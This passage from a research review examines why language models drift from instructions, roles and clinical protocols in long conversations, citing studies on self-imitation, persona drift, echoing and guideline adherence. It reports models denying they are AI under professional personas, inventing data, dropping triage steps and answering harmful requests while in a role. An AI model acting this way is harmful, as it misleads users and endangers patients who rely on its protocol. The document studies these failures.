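The model's training also made some instructions easier to follow. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of the fixed-answer instructions to say something friendly or true, such as "I love being helpful", but only 6% of those to say the opposite. In the corresponding tasks with fresh answers, the gap was only one percentage point.

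Fresh answers might help a model keep following the instruction because it has to work on the question, or because its replies differ from one another. Camassa and Shiller tested these explanations separately on three of the models. In one extra task, the model had to classify each question as science or humanities, which takes some thought but produces one-word replies. In two others, it had to ignore the question and write a few sentences on a set topic. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 17% of the time when classifying and 79% and 94% of the time when writing sentences. Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern with smaller differences. Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern, following the instruction 93% of the time when classifying and 51% and 73% when writing. Varied output therefore protected two of the three models, which suggests a pattern but doesn't establish a general rule.

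A triage nurse's replies vary a good deal, so the results for fresh answers are more relevant. But some protocol steps, such as a request to confirm a summary, use nearly the same words each time. Replies that otherwise have nothing in common can also omit the same step.

Reasoning before the answer raised GPT-5.2's compliance on fresh answers from 57% to 92%, and Hermes-4's from 4% to 60%. On fixed answers, it raised GPT-5.2's compliance to 64%, from 10% or 17% (the paper gives both figures). The researchers tested reasoning in only these two models.

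Hermes-4's written reasoning shows two different kinds of failure. In one case, the instructed answer was "USA". Hermes-4 wrote that the earlier replies of "EU" were mistakes and that every answer from then on should be "USA", but it then answered "EU". In the other case, the instruction was to translate into Russian, and the transcript contained 43 French translations. Hermes-4 restated the instruction correctly, but wrote that the user had probably meant French, and translated into French.

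The second conclusion is wrong, but a user who received 43 French translations without complaining has given some evidence of being content with French. A transcript can affect a model both as a pattern to copy and as evidence of what the user will accept. If the evidence matters, telling the model that someone else wrote the replies should help. Camassa and Shiller tried this with six models, and it helped in five. Gemma 3 12B rose from 14% to 54%, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%, though each figure comes from a small number of trials.

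Asking a model whether it will follow the rule is not a reliable check. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the fixed-answer instructions 14% of the time, but it followed them 93% of the time. Making the prediction also changed how often some models complied. Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance fell from 41% to 14%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10% to 33%.

#### From inserted replies to natural conversations

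By inserting replies, researchers can control the history and show that it affects what the model does next, but they can't measure how often a model would break the rule without those replies. Camassa and Shiller's histories are also unusually one-sided, since every earlier reply breaks the instruction in the same way and the user never objects. In a real call, the model follows most rules most of the time, and its lapses differ from one another.

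*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) used mixed histories on a long task. The more errors the researchers inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning removed the effect more completely here than in Camassa and Shiller's study, though the task and the models were different.

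In many jobs, a model's mistake also changes something outside the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the experiments on self-imitation inserted errors in settings with no outside environment to change. If a triage model has booked the wrong appointment, deleting the message about it leaves the appointment in the calendar.

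*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) examines a task closer to a professional's ordinary work. Nine models played the controller for 36 exchanges from a real flight around San Francisco Bay, with the pilot's side fixed. In some conversations each model built on its own earlier replies, and in others the researchers replaced those replies with the real controller's. They also varied the system prompt, from a bare role to a long script with many restrictions.

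Under the long script, a model that gave one bare "Roger" became more likely to give another. In the study's worked example, a model answered "Roger" three turns in a row, so it failed to end radar service and hand the pilot over to the next facility. When the history contained the real controller's replies instead, the model completed the same handover and gave the correct frequency. Under this script, swapping in the controller's replies made all nine models' wording more like the controller's. The swap made little difference under the three lightest prompts, so models seem to copy their own mistakes only when the prompt makes a first one likely. The real replies added good examples as well as removing bad ones, and the study can't show which mattered more.

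Good examples also led to errors. The real controller had quoted wind and pressure readings. Models with those replies in their history began to quote readings too, but made up the numbers.

How much self-imitation matters in ordinary conversations is harder to establish. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, studied problems in which the user reveals or corrects information bit by bit. They selected conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though the model usually solved the problem when it had all the information at once. GPT-4o traced roughly 70% to 90% of these failures to the model's earlier replies. The last two replies resembled each other just as much in conversations that ended well, which suggests that models hold on to good and bad work alike. (The researchers also developed a training method to counter this.)

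Editing a conversation's history and rerunning the model gives stronger evidence of what went wrong than asking a language model to judge. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's earlier replies in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on tasks such as coding and maths. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of conversations, the gain was 0.069. It was almost the same (0.068) when the replacement was as long as the original reply, so the harm came from the content of the old replies rather than their length.

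The team also took 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version of the task, and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements did not change the result, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved it. Some of these improvements may be due to chance, since each conversation had about six replies to try.

The small average doesn't necessarily conflict with Chen and colleagues' large percentages, because earlier replies can do little harm on average and still cause most of the failures in conversations selected for having failed. Earlier replies can also be largely unnecessary, since *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models often did about as well with a shortened history of a real conversation as with the full one. None of these three studies tested a standing protocol.

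#### One skipped question on the triage line

A mother calls a model acting as a nurse about three children with the same stomach bug. For the first child, the model goes straight from the symptoms to advice about fluids and a morning appointment, without asking about danger signs. The mother thanks it and describes the second child. The transcript now contains a complete example of handling a sick child without that question. The example is recent and closely matches what the model has to do next, while the rule is a general sentence many turns back. If the model skips the question again, then by the time the mother gets to the third child, who is confused and hard to wake, the transcript contains two examples of leaving it out.

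Self-imitation could produce drift even if the system prompt's own influence never changed. Imagine that a model breaks a standing limit in 5% of its replies until its first breach, and in 30% of its replies after that. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of a breach in reply *t* is

$$0.05 \times 0.95^{t-1} + 0.30 \times \left(1-0.95^{t-1}\right),$$

which is 5% at the first reply, 14% at the tenth and 21% at the twentieth. A graph of the average would show a smooth decline, although no single call declines smoothly. Some calls stay at 5% throughout, and others jump to 30%.

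If dilution were the only cause, breaches would become more common as a call went on, whether or not it had an early breach. A clinic could check this by comparing calls of the same length to see whether late breaches are concentrated in those that had an early one. Difficult callers would produce the same pattern by causing both early and late breaches, so a firmer test would be to replay a call with the early breach corrected and see whether the late one still occurs.

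### The other speaker's words and wishes

A model can also pick up habits from the caller's half of the transcript. In Li and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the copy told to reply in French could also be tested for the joy its partner was told to express. As the conversation went on, LLaMA2-chat-70B increasingly followed its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

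The researchers also ran conversations in which the partner had no instruction of its own, and concluded that the partner's instruction had not caused the original drift. A model can therefore drift from its own instruction without adopting someone else's.

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) examines a more complete loss of role, in which a model abandons its assigned part and mirrors the other speaker. On a triage line, a model playing the nurse might start describing symptoms and asking for advice. The study ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of models in four domains. Echoing occurred in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the domain. It tended to appear once a model had taken seven or more turns, and it still occurred in 32.8% of conversations with advanced reasoning models.

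In both studies, models talked to other models. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that people steer a conversation in ways that another model does not, so the rates they report shouldn't be applied to human callers. The rates are still relevant to tests with simulated users. Two models that sound alike may lead each other out of role more than a nurse and a patient would. The simulated patient can also slip out of its role and start offering medical advice.

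A caller's wishes can influence a model even when it keeps its own manner. Post-training rewards replies that people like, and people often like agreement. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites evidence that more conversational context can make models more agreeable, and suggests that this may lead them to depart from roles that require less welcome replies. A tired parent who says "I just need to know whether to come in" is making a reasonable request, and a helpful reply to it skips the protocol's questions. Accepting a client's version of events is a related problem, with separate evidence from legal interviews.

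*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) compared the effect of changing wishes with the effect of extra turns. Models scored 0.778 when they received a task in a single message. When the user gave the final request at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed, they scored 0.734. When the user arrived at the same request through a series of changes, over the same number of turns, they scored 0.469. The extra turns alone lowered the score only slightly, which is further evidence against length as the main cause. But when the request changed, models also had to work out which version still applied. A triage protocol stays the same throughout the call, so scores could fall less there.

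On a real call, the causes can reinforce one another. The tired parent's request leads the model to skip one question, that omission becomes an example for later replies, and every further exchange adds to the text that competes with the protocol. Readers can't tell from the transcript alone which of these led the model to name a dose at the fifteenth turn. To find out, someone would have to rerun the call with one thing changed, such as the early reply, the parent's wording or the amount of small talk.

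## The assigned professional role and the default assistant

Many system prompts begin with a role, such as "You are an experienced attorney", and some contain little else. The role could change the model's manner, so that it writes in measured legal prose and calls the user a client. It could also change the knowledge the model draws on, or the duties it performs, such as checking for a conflict of interest before hearing the details, or asking when the events happened in case a deadline is close.

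A model can sound right for a professional role without following the role's rules. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a conceptual paper, describes a model in a non-clinical role that hears about burning during urination and answers that this sounds like a urinary tract infection. Its tone may suit the role, but the role doesn't allow a diagnosis. It would be worrying if a model on a triage line sounded like a nurse for the whole call but left out the nurse's questions, because the caller has little to judge by except how it sounds.

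### What a role sentence changes

A role has a large effect on how a model describes itself. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open-weight models where their expertise came from and what its limits were. With no role, or as a plain AI assistant, the models acknowledged being an AI in more than 99% of replies. When assigned one of four professional roles, they did so in 36% of replies on average. The rate was lowest, at 24%, for the role of a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience. In one conversation, one model described its medical school, six-year residency and thousands of operations.

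Assigning a model a professional role doesn't give it extra knowledge. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested expert roles in their guides for users. In *Playing Pretend*, a report from the Wharton business school, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this advice on six models from 2024 and 2025. They used 198 doctoral-level science questions and 300 hard questions in engineering, law and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times under each prompt. Expert roles did not reliably raise accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question.

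Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception, doing modestly better on the second set under all five expert roles and gaining 9 percentage points as an engineer. But Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 10 points on the science questions when told that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up, so an isolated gain is weak evidence that a role adds expertise. Gemini 2.5 Flash also refused to answer in more than 10 of 25 attempts, on average, when its assigned expertise was in the wrong field. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that roles matter less for accuracy than people assumed when language models first came out, but still change the kind of response a user gets. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) likewise found that expert roles improved tone and format but lowered accuracy on questions of knowledge, and that longer role descriptions lowered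 it further.

In medicine, a role can also change how readily a model judges a case to be an emergency. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested five clinical models: MedGemma 27B and four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1. One added sentence assigned the model the role of an emergency department physician or nurse. The model then read a case and chose between staying at home, routine care and emergency care. The cases came from 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, and from 201 descriptions of more routine complaints.

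The emergency roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 points in the emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 points in primary care. These figures come from the paper's results section, although its abstract calls the gain and the loss comparable. The roles also made models choose emergency care more often, by as much as 21 points in one model. That shift would produce the same pattern even if the models got no better at telling which patients need emergency care. Suppose a model sends 60% of all patients to emergency care whatever their complaint, and a new role raises that to 80%. Its accuracy rises by 20 points among real emergencies and falls by up to 20 points among the other patients.

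Abdullahi and colleagues tested only emergency roles, so a family doctor's role might have had the opposite effect. Adding "cautious" or "bold" to the physician's role did not reliably control the models either. The cautious version of the largest HuatuoGPT model chose emergency care slightly more often than the bold one, while the bold version of MedGemma chose it more often than the cautious one. When judging safety, three clinicians who co-wrote the paper mostly preferred the answers written under medical roles. They had low confidence in 96% of their judgments about the reasoning behind triage decisions.

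#### Better documents, weaker obedience

These tests gave the model a question with a fixed set of answers. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, looked at longer pieces of work. They took real requests in which a user had assigned a role, and made a second version of each without the role. They added the same constraints to both versions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, and used each version to start a conversation of three to five turns with a simulated user. A judge scored the depth of expertise and whether the work was complete and usable, and a program checked the constraints. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points, when the request included the role.

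| Model | Depth of expertise | Completeness of the work | Constraints followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | +19 | +16 | −29 |
| Three smaller Qwen3.5 models | +18 to +20 | +13 to +14 | −25 to −27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +11 | +4 | −29 |
| GPT-5.4 | +8 | +10 | −20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1 | +4 | −30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | −5 | −17 |

A role can therefore affect more than tone. In one example, a request about predicting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries produced a generic plan. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", the plan included a warning that the usual treatment with large amounts of fluid could endanger those with brain injuries. Judges from other model families also found gains in depth and completeness. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no such gains, so a role doesn't always produce them.

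The last column is more troubling for anyone who puts a role and a list of rules in the same prompt, because all eight models followed the constraints less often with a role. Roles tend to produce longer answers, but length does not explain the drop, which was almost the same after Ji and colleagues adjusted for it. Compliance fell most for constraints on the body of the text and less for those on its outer structure. However, these constraints concern form, and the role was in the user's message, so the size of the drop may be different for clinical rules in a system prompt.

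"Completeness" here is also narrower than following a process. It means that a checklist has all its parts or that a program is more than an outline. A model can write an excellent triage checklist and still not ask the caller any of the questions on it.

#### Duties that the role leaves unstated

Diep's second experiment suggests that a model is more likely to perform a duty if the prompt names the duty and the situation it applies to, rather than only a general principle. With the neurosurgeon prompt alone, models disclosed that they were AI in 23% of replies. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" to that prompt raised the rate to only 26%, while adding an instruction to answer honestly if asked about the model's true nature raised it to 67%. The effect of the more specific instruction ranged from a fall of 8 points in one model to a rise of almost 90 in another.

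Research on other kinds of persona fits this. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites evidence that how a task is framed explains several times more of a model's behavior than its assigned persona does. It also cites evidence that the persona effects that carry over between settings come from descriptions whose words correspond to actions. "Ask about chest pain" describes an action, whereas "experienced" and "caring" do not.

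Telling a model its professional duties does not guarantee that it will judge correctly when they apply. *R²A* (2026) tested a fixed description of an accountable professional, who asks a question when essential information is missing, answers directly when it isn't, and admits when they can't do a task. The description helped on some tasks, made little difference on others and worsened results on several.

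### The default assistant inside the model

When a role doesn't state a duty, the model's behavior has to come from its training. Post-training gives a model a *default assistant persona*, the helpful, agreeable manner it has when no other role is assigned. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews an argument that this persona is also loosely defined, and that the model fills it in from many different examples of helpful behavior.

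Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this persona in the internal activity of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They assigned each model 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had it answer the same 240 questions in every role. For each role they averaged the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes while producing a reply. They did the same for replies in its normal manner. The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between the normal average and the average across roles:

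$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r,$$

where each *h̄* is an average activation and *R* is the number of roles that the model fully adopted. Projecting a new reply's activations onto *a* shows how close the model is to its default. In all three models, this axis was similar to the main direction along which the roles differed from one another. Bards and ghosts were at the far end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near the assistant.

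To check that the axis affects behavior, the researchers pushed the models' activations along it. They used 50 roles close to the default, including lawyer, researcher and debugger. Without a push, the models typically took on the role but still called themselves AI. When pushed away from the default, they were more likely to claim a different identity. Qwen 3, in the role of an economist, said it came from São Paulo. Diep's models dropped their AI identity much more readily, without any push. The prompts may explain some of the difference, since Diep's gave the model a human career and then asked about it. Most of the models were also different, which may have contributed.

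The lawyer role is much closer to the default assistant than the pirate role is, so a lapse is harder to spot. A user will notice at once if a model playing a pirate falls back to its default, but a model playing a lawyer may still sound professional after it has stopped doing what a lawyer would do. This is an inference from the map of roles, since Lu and colleagues did not score whether models carried out professional duties.

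In conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, models with no assigned role stayed near their default position on the axis while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in philosophical talks about AI and in therapy-like talks with distressed users. Practical questions and clearly bounded tasks kept models near the default. The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the change from its previous reply.

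In one conversation, Qwen 3 began by playing an information broker who helped with insider trading, and it answered harmful requests in that role. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range, and it then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns. The return to the default was welcome in this case. But a caller who asks how to treat a twisted ankle is also making a practical request, and it might return a model playing a triage nurse to the default in the same way.

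### A hundred rounds in character

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested whether models stay in a role over conversations of more than 100 rounds. They used seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. They assigned the models eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*, and also ran each model without a role. In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character about its life. In the other half, the user made everyday requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. They cut each conversation at ten points, from the start to the end, and added the same test questions after each cut.

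The models gradually stopped acting like their assigned characters in both kinds of conversation, and did so faster when the user made everyday requests. They matched the character's style less closely, showed less knowledge of the character's background and became worse at avoiding references to being an AI. They returned to their ordinary behavior instead. On a personality test, their answers moved away from the character's profile and toward those of the same model without a role. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished answers given with a role from those given without one had fallen by 41%. No conversation exceeded a model's input limit, so the role was still in the model's input.

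Staying in character made models worse at following instructions. On IFBench, which uses a program to check whether replies meet precise constraints, models with a role were less accurate than models without one at most points in the conversation. Models with a role also did worse on general instructions at first. In the interviews, they caught up as the character faded, which suggests that some of the improvement came from losing the role. The evidence on general instructions is weaker, because the LLM judge agreed with a human rater in only 58% of a sample of two-way comparisons. Larger models stayed in character better and had a smaller drop in instruction following, but even the largest had both problems.

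Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the role. Everyday requests could also speed up the loss of the role because the model imitates its own earlier replies. A model playing a vampire has little chance to express the character's opinions in a shortbread recipe, so such requests fill the transcript with examples of ordinary assistance. Each answer to an interview question instead adds an example of the character speaking.

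The study doesn't show that a model keeps up a role's manner longer than its duties, because the characters' manner faded along with everything else and they had no professional duties to neglect. The study also describes a tutor who is supposed to teach by asking questions but gradually starts giving direct explanations, each of them correct. That would be very similar to a nurse who stops asking about danger signs, but the tutor is only an illustration and was not tested.

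A long conversation does not always bring a model back to its default either. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organizations in long coding sessions, one of which ran to 9,643 steps. Some models moved away from their normal assistant manner almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Answers to simple factual questions stayed almost the same. A single reminder largely restored the assistant's manner. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares different timings for such reminders.

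### When the software drops the role

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered a greeting by treating Paul as someone else. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traced the failure to the surrounding software, which put Paul's role text into the system prompt at the start of a session but left it out on every later turn. In a logged session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478. The conversation remained, including everything the model had already written as Paul.

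Fraile Navarro used the fault as an experiment. The software sent the agent between one and 15 automated check-ins, and then a person greeted it. When the role text was missing after the first turn, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong. In most of them the agent treated Paul as a third party, and in many it also denied being connected to the chat service the person was using. When the software sent the role text on every turn, none of 20 sessions went wrong. Sessions fared as badly after one check-in as after 15, so the number of turns was not the cause.

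Earlier conversation could keep the role going for a while after the role text was missing. In 20 sessions, the agent had previously had a conversation with a person that was rich in Paul's character, instead of an automated check-in, and it never treated Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro also restored the role text just before the greeting in ten sessions, and this worked in all of them.

Some failures were hard to see. When some agents returned to normal conversation after the user objected, Fraile Navarro asked them who was speaking. Of these 18 agents, one answered as Paul and 17 as Claude, some explaining that "Paul" was just the bot's name. All 17 agents that still had the role text answered as Paul. (These counts use categories revised after the coders disagreed, but the original categories gave a similar contrast, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.) In another test, where the greeting did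 not mention Paul, all ten conversations looked normal, but all ten agents identified themselves as Claude when asked.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing an agent that keeps a role's manner after losing another part of the role. But the part it lost was its account of who it was, and nobody checked whether it still did Paul's job. The agent was also no longer under an instruction to be Paul. The remaining 27,000 characters of its system prompt belonged to the surrounding software and may have helped to establish the Claude identity, so training may not be the only source. The experiment covers one model and one software setup. For a clinic, its most useful lesson is to log the text that reaches the model on every turn, because a model whose protocol is missing can look exactly like one that has drifted from it.

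### How much the default can explain

A persistent default could account for both kinds of failure on a triage line. A model that never fully leaves its default would answer the caller's question in its first reply without asking about danger signs, while one that leaves and later returns to it would begin well and then skip questions. Both explanations are plausible, and the fading characters and Qwen 3's return from its broker role support the second. But none of these studies measured whether a model closer to its default skips more protocol steps.

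Unwritten duties and long lists of rules can also explain many omissions, even if the model has not returned to another persona. The term "the default assistant" may add little if it means only that post-training rewarded direct answers and the model still gives them.

Therapy does not fit this idea neatly. Lu and colleagues found that conversations with distressed users moved models away from the default assistant, so its agreeableness may not be the cause when a model validates a client too much. In one conversation, Qwen 3 promised an increasingly isolated user that it would be with them forever. When the researchers limited how far its activations could move from the default, it encouraged the user to seek other people's support.

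A researcher could test this idea on the triage line by running the same calls with no role, with one sentence making the model a nurse, and with the full protocol, and recording which questions the model leaves out at each stage. If the default assistant is responsible, the model with the protocol should increasingly leave out the same questions as the model with no role. With an open model, the researcher could also push the activations toward or away from the default and count the questions about danger signs. If the count stayed the same, distance from the default would be a poor explanation for the missing questions, even if the model's voice changed.

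## Medicine: recognising a guideline and acting on it

Medical bodies write down much of what doctors and nurses should do. In a *clinical practice guideline*, an expert panel weighs the evidence on a condition and recommends how to screen for, diagnose or treat it. Researchers can use each recommendation to test first whether a model recognises the advice and then whether it gives that advice to a patient who needs it. The difference between the two results is the knowing-applying gap.

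### What counts as knowing

If a model recognizes a share *K* of the recommendations in a test and applies a share *A*, the gap is *K* − *A*. This number does not reveal how often the model fails to apply a recommendation that it recognizes. If that share is *G*, the totals only set limits on it:

$$\max(0,\,K-A)\;\le\;G\;\le\;\min(K,\,1-A).$$

Suppose a model recognises 80% of recommendations (*K*) and applies 60% (*A*). The share it recognises but does not apply (*G*) is 20% if it recognises every recommendation it applies, and 40% if it recognises every recommendation it fails to apply. To find the true figure, researchers have to match the two results for each recommendation.

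The size of the gap also depends on how a study defines knowing. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which leading models scored between 0.90 and 0.95. They scored about 0.50 in multi-turn dialogues. Models can lose marks in a dialogue for reasons that multiple-choice questions don't test, so some of the drop comes from the change of task.

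*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment, used a much stricter definition. It counted only cases in which a model named the right next step in its reasoning but left it out of its decision. This happened in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model. The most cautious models did this most often, frequently because they named an acceptable treatment and then asked for more information instead of choosing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did it least because it committed to a treatment more readily, but it often chose the wrong one, so a low rate does not guarantee good care.

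### One conversation, two tests

In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise clinical guidelines and apply them. Their benchmark, CPGBench, draws on 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations, dating from 2015 to August 2025. GPT-4o extracted 32,155 recommendations from these guidelines, covering 24 specialties. For each recommendation, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation between a patient and a doctor in which the doctor follows it.

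One recommendation concerns adults with Down syndrome who have no symptoms of diabetes. From the age of 30, they should have a blood test for type 2 diabetes every three years. In the written conversation, the doctor might tell a 31-year-old patient, "We'll check your blood sugar now, and then every three years." (This line is invented.)

In the recognition test, which Tan and colleagues call detection, the model reads the whole conversation, including the doctor's line. A system prompt tells it to list every guideline recommendation it finds and name the guideline each comes from. The model passes if its list includes diabetes screening.

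The researchers call the application test adherence. They delete the doctor's line and everything after it, so the conversation ends with a message from the patient, and the model has to write the doctor's reply. The model passes if its reply contains the main point of the recommendation. The instructions for the LLM judge include an example of a failing reply, which tells a patient called Jamie that last year's cholesterol was slightly high and proposes blood tests, a physical exam and a plan for screening and vaccinations. The reply is friendly and sensible, but it never mentions diabetes or blood sugar.

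Recognition is much easier than application because the transcript already contains the doctor's advice. A model can pass by picking out that advice, even if it could never have produced it. In the application test, the model sees only the shortened conversation, with no guideline text, system prompt or instruction to follow guidelines. A model that fails this test has therefore missed an unwritten professional duty rather than disobeyed a protocol.

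The table gives the results for all eight models, which date from April 2024 to August 2025. The last column covers 6,632 safety-critical recommendations, for which an omission or delay could cause severe harm within hours or days.

| Model | Recognized | Named the guideline | Applied | Applied, safety-critical only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
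| Baichuan-M2 32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% | 32.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% | 16.7% |

A model's recognition score is a poor predictor of how often it will apply a recommendation. GPT-5 and Llama 3 8B recognized almost the same share of recommendations, but GPT-5 applied nearly three times as many. Baichuan-M2, a model trained for medical work, had the lowest recognition score and the third-highest application score. Every model recognized a larger share of the safety-critical recommendations than of recommendations overall but applied a smaller share, though GPT-5's application score was only two points lower.

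By the formula above, GPT-5 recognized but failed to apply between 16% and 37% of the recommendations. This range counts a recommendation as known if the model recognized it, which is a lenient standard because the model could rarely name the guideline.

#### What the clinicians checked

Fifty-six clinicians rated 1,500 of the conversations. They found that almost all contained the intended recommendation, and that the shortened versions led up to it reasonably. They also found minor clinical faults in more than half, such as the doctor gathering too little information or not mentioning a treatment's risks.

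Clinicians and medical postgraduates then scored 600 replies in each test, to check the judge. On replies that they considered a clear match or a clear failure, the judge agreed with them well. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.84 for recognition and 0.70 for application. But these figures leave out the many replies that the human raters called partial matches, which made up 41% of the recognition sample and 44% of the application sample. The judge passed about 80% of the partial matches for recognition and only 43% of those for application. If it had been equally generous in both tests, the application score in this sample would have been higher by

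$$0.44 \times (0.80 - 0.43) \approx 0.16,$$

or 16 percentage points. The average gap for the eight models is 37 points, so uneven grading may account for a sizable part of it.

The grading was lenient in other ways. When a guideline advised against a treatment, a reply passed if it didn't suggest that treatment. GPT-4o received credit for matching a recommendation to use tebentafusp, a drug for a rare eye cancer, although it mentioned only that immunotherapy might be an option.

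The test also allows only one reply, so a model would fail if it asked Jamie another question before bringing up diabetes, as a good doctor might. Still, timing and grading seem unlikely to explain why Llama 3 8B left out five in six of the safety-critical recommendations.

### With the guideline in the prompt

A model that fails to produce a recommendation by itself can be given the text of the guideline, but it may still leave out part of what the guideline requires. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested this with guidelines that had changed. When Qwen3-4B received the updated evidence, 90.8% of its answers reflected the change and 80.2% were clinically correct, but only 58.5% included everything that the revision required. Qwen3-4B is a small model, so a larger one might do better.

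In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues gave 16 models guidelines to work through. They built their benchmark, MEGA-CDP, from 2,274 guidelines in English and Chinese. GPT-5.2 turned each guideline into a tree of yes-or-no questions about the patient, with a medical conclusion at the end of every branch. A route from the first question to a conclusion is a *clinical decision pathway*. The guidelines produced 42,353 pathways, and GPT-5.2 wrote a patient case to fit each one. The researchers tested the models on 7,458 cases, whose pathways averaged about six questions.

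In the single-turn version, the model receives the guideline and the complete case, then writes out its steps and its conclusion. In the multi-turn version, it receives the guideline and the patient's reason for coming. It has to get everything else by asking a simulated patient one question at a time, and the patient answers only "Yes" or "No". The prompt tells the model to follow the guideline strictly in order, without skipping steps, and not to use outside medical knowledge.

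To score a run, GPT-5.4 mini compares each of the model's steps with each step of the reference pathway. A method called dynamic time warping then finds the best way to line up the two sequences without changing the order of either. If *C* is the similarity of two paired steps, from 0 to 1, and the best alignment has *L* pairs, the mismatch is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{pairs}}(1-C).$$

Suppose the pathway asks about age, then pregnancy, then blood pressure, and the model skips pregnancy. The age and blood pressure questions match perfectly. The pathway's pregnancy question has to be paired with the model's question about either age or blood pressure. If the judge gives that pair a similarity of 0.25, the mismatch is (0 + 0.75 + 0)/3, or 25%.

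| Model | Mismatch, full case given | Right conclusion, full case given | Mismatch, model asks | Right conclusion, model asks | Finished in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 75% | 56% | 45% | 99% |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | 42% | 67% | 68% | 35% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45% | 65% | 65% | 29% | 78% |
| Qwen3 235B | 41% | 76% | 64% | 27% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 63% | 67% | 24% | 75% |
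| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 47% | 58% | 92% | 4% | 24% |
| Average of all 16 | 40% | 65% | 67% | 25% | 84% |

The models did far worse when they had to ask the questions themselves. Some of the drop comes from conversations that never reached a conclusion in the required form. But even in the conversations it finished, GPT-5.4 was right only about 32% of the time, half its score when given the full case.

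As in the ten-step protocol, small errors at each step could produce a drop of this size. Over six steps, a 75% chance of the right conclusion corresponds to about 95% accuracy per step, and a 45% chance to about 88%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that a wrong turn never leads to the right answer. The second assumption does not always hold. In one false-pass, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the correct conclusion after leaving out steps, adding unnecessary ones and asking others in the wrong order.

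Baichuan-M3's developers built it from Qwen3 235B and trained it further on clinical decisions. When it had to ask questions, it reached more correct conclusions than Qwen3 but followed the pathway less closely. Chen and colleagues suggest that its medical training may not suit a task in which it must rely on the guideline it receives.

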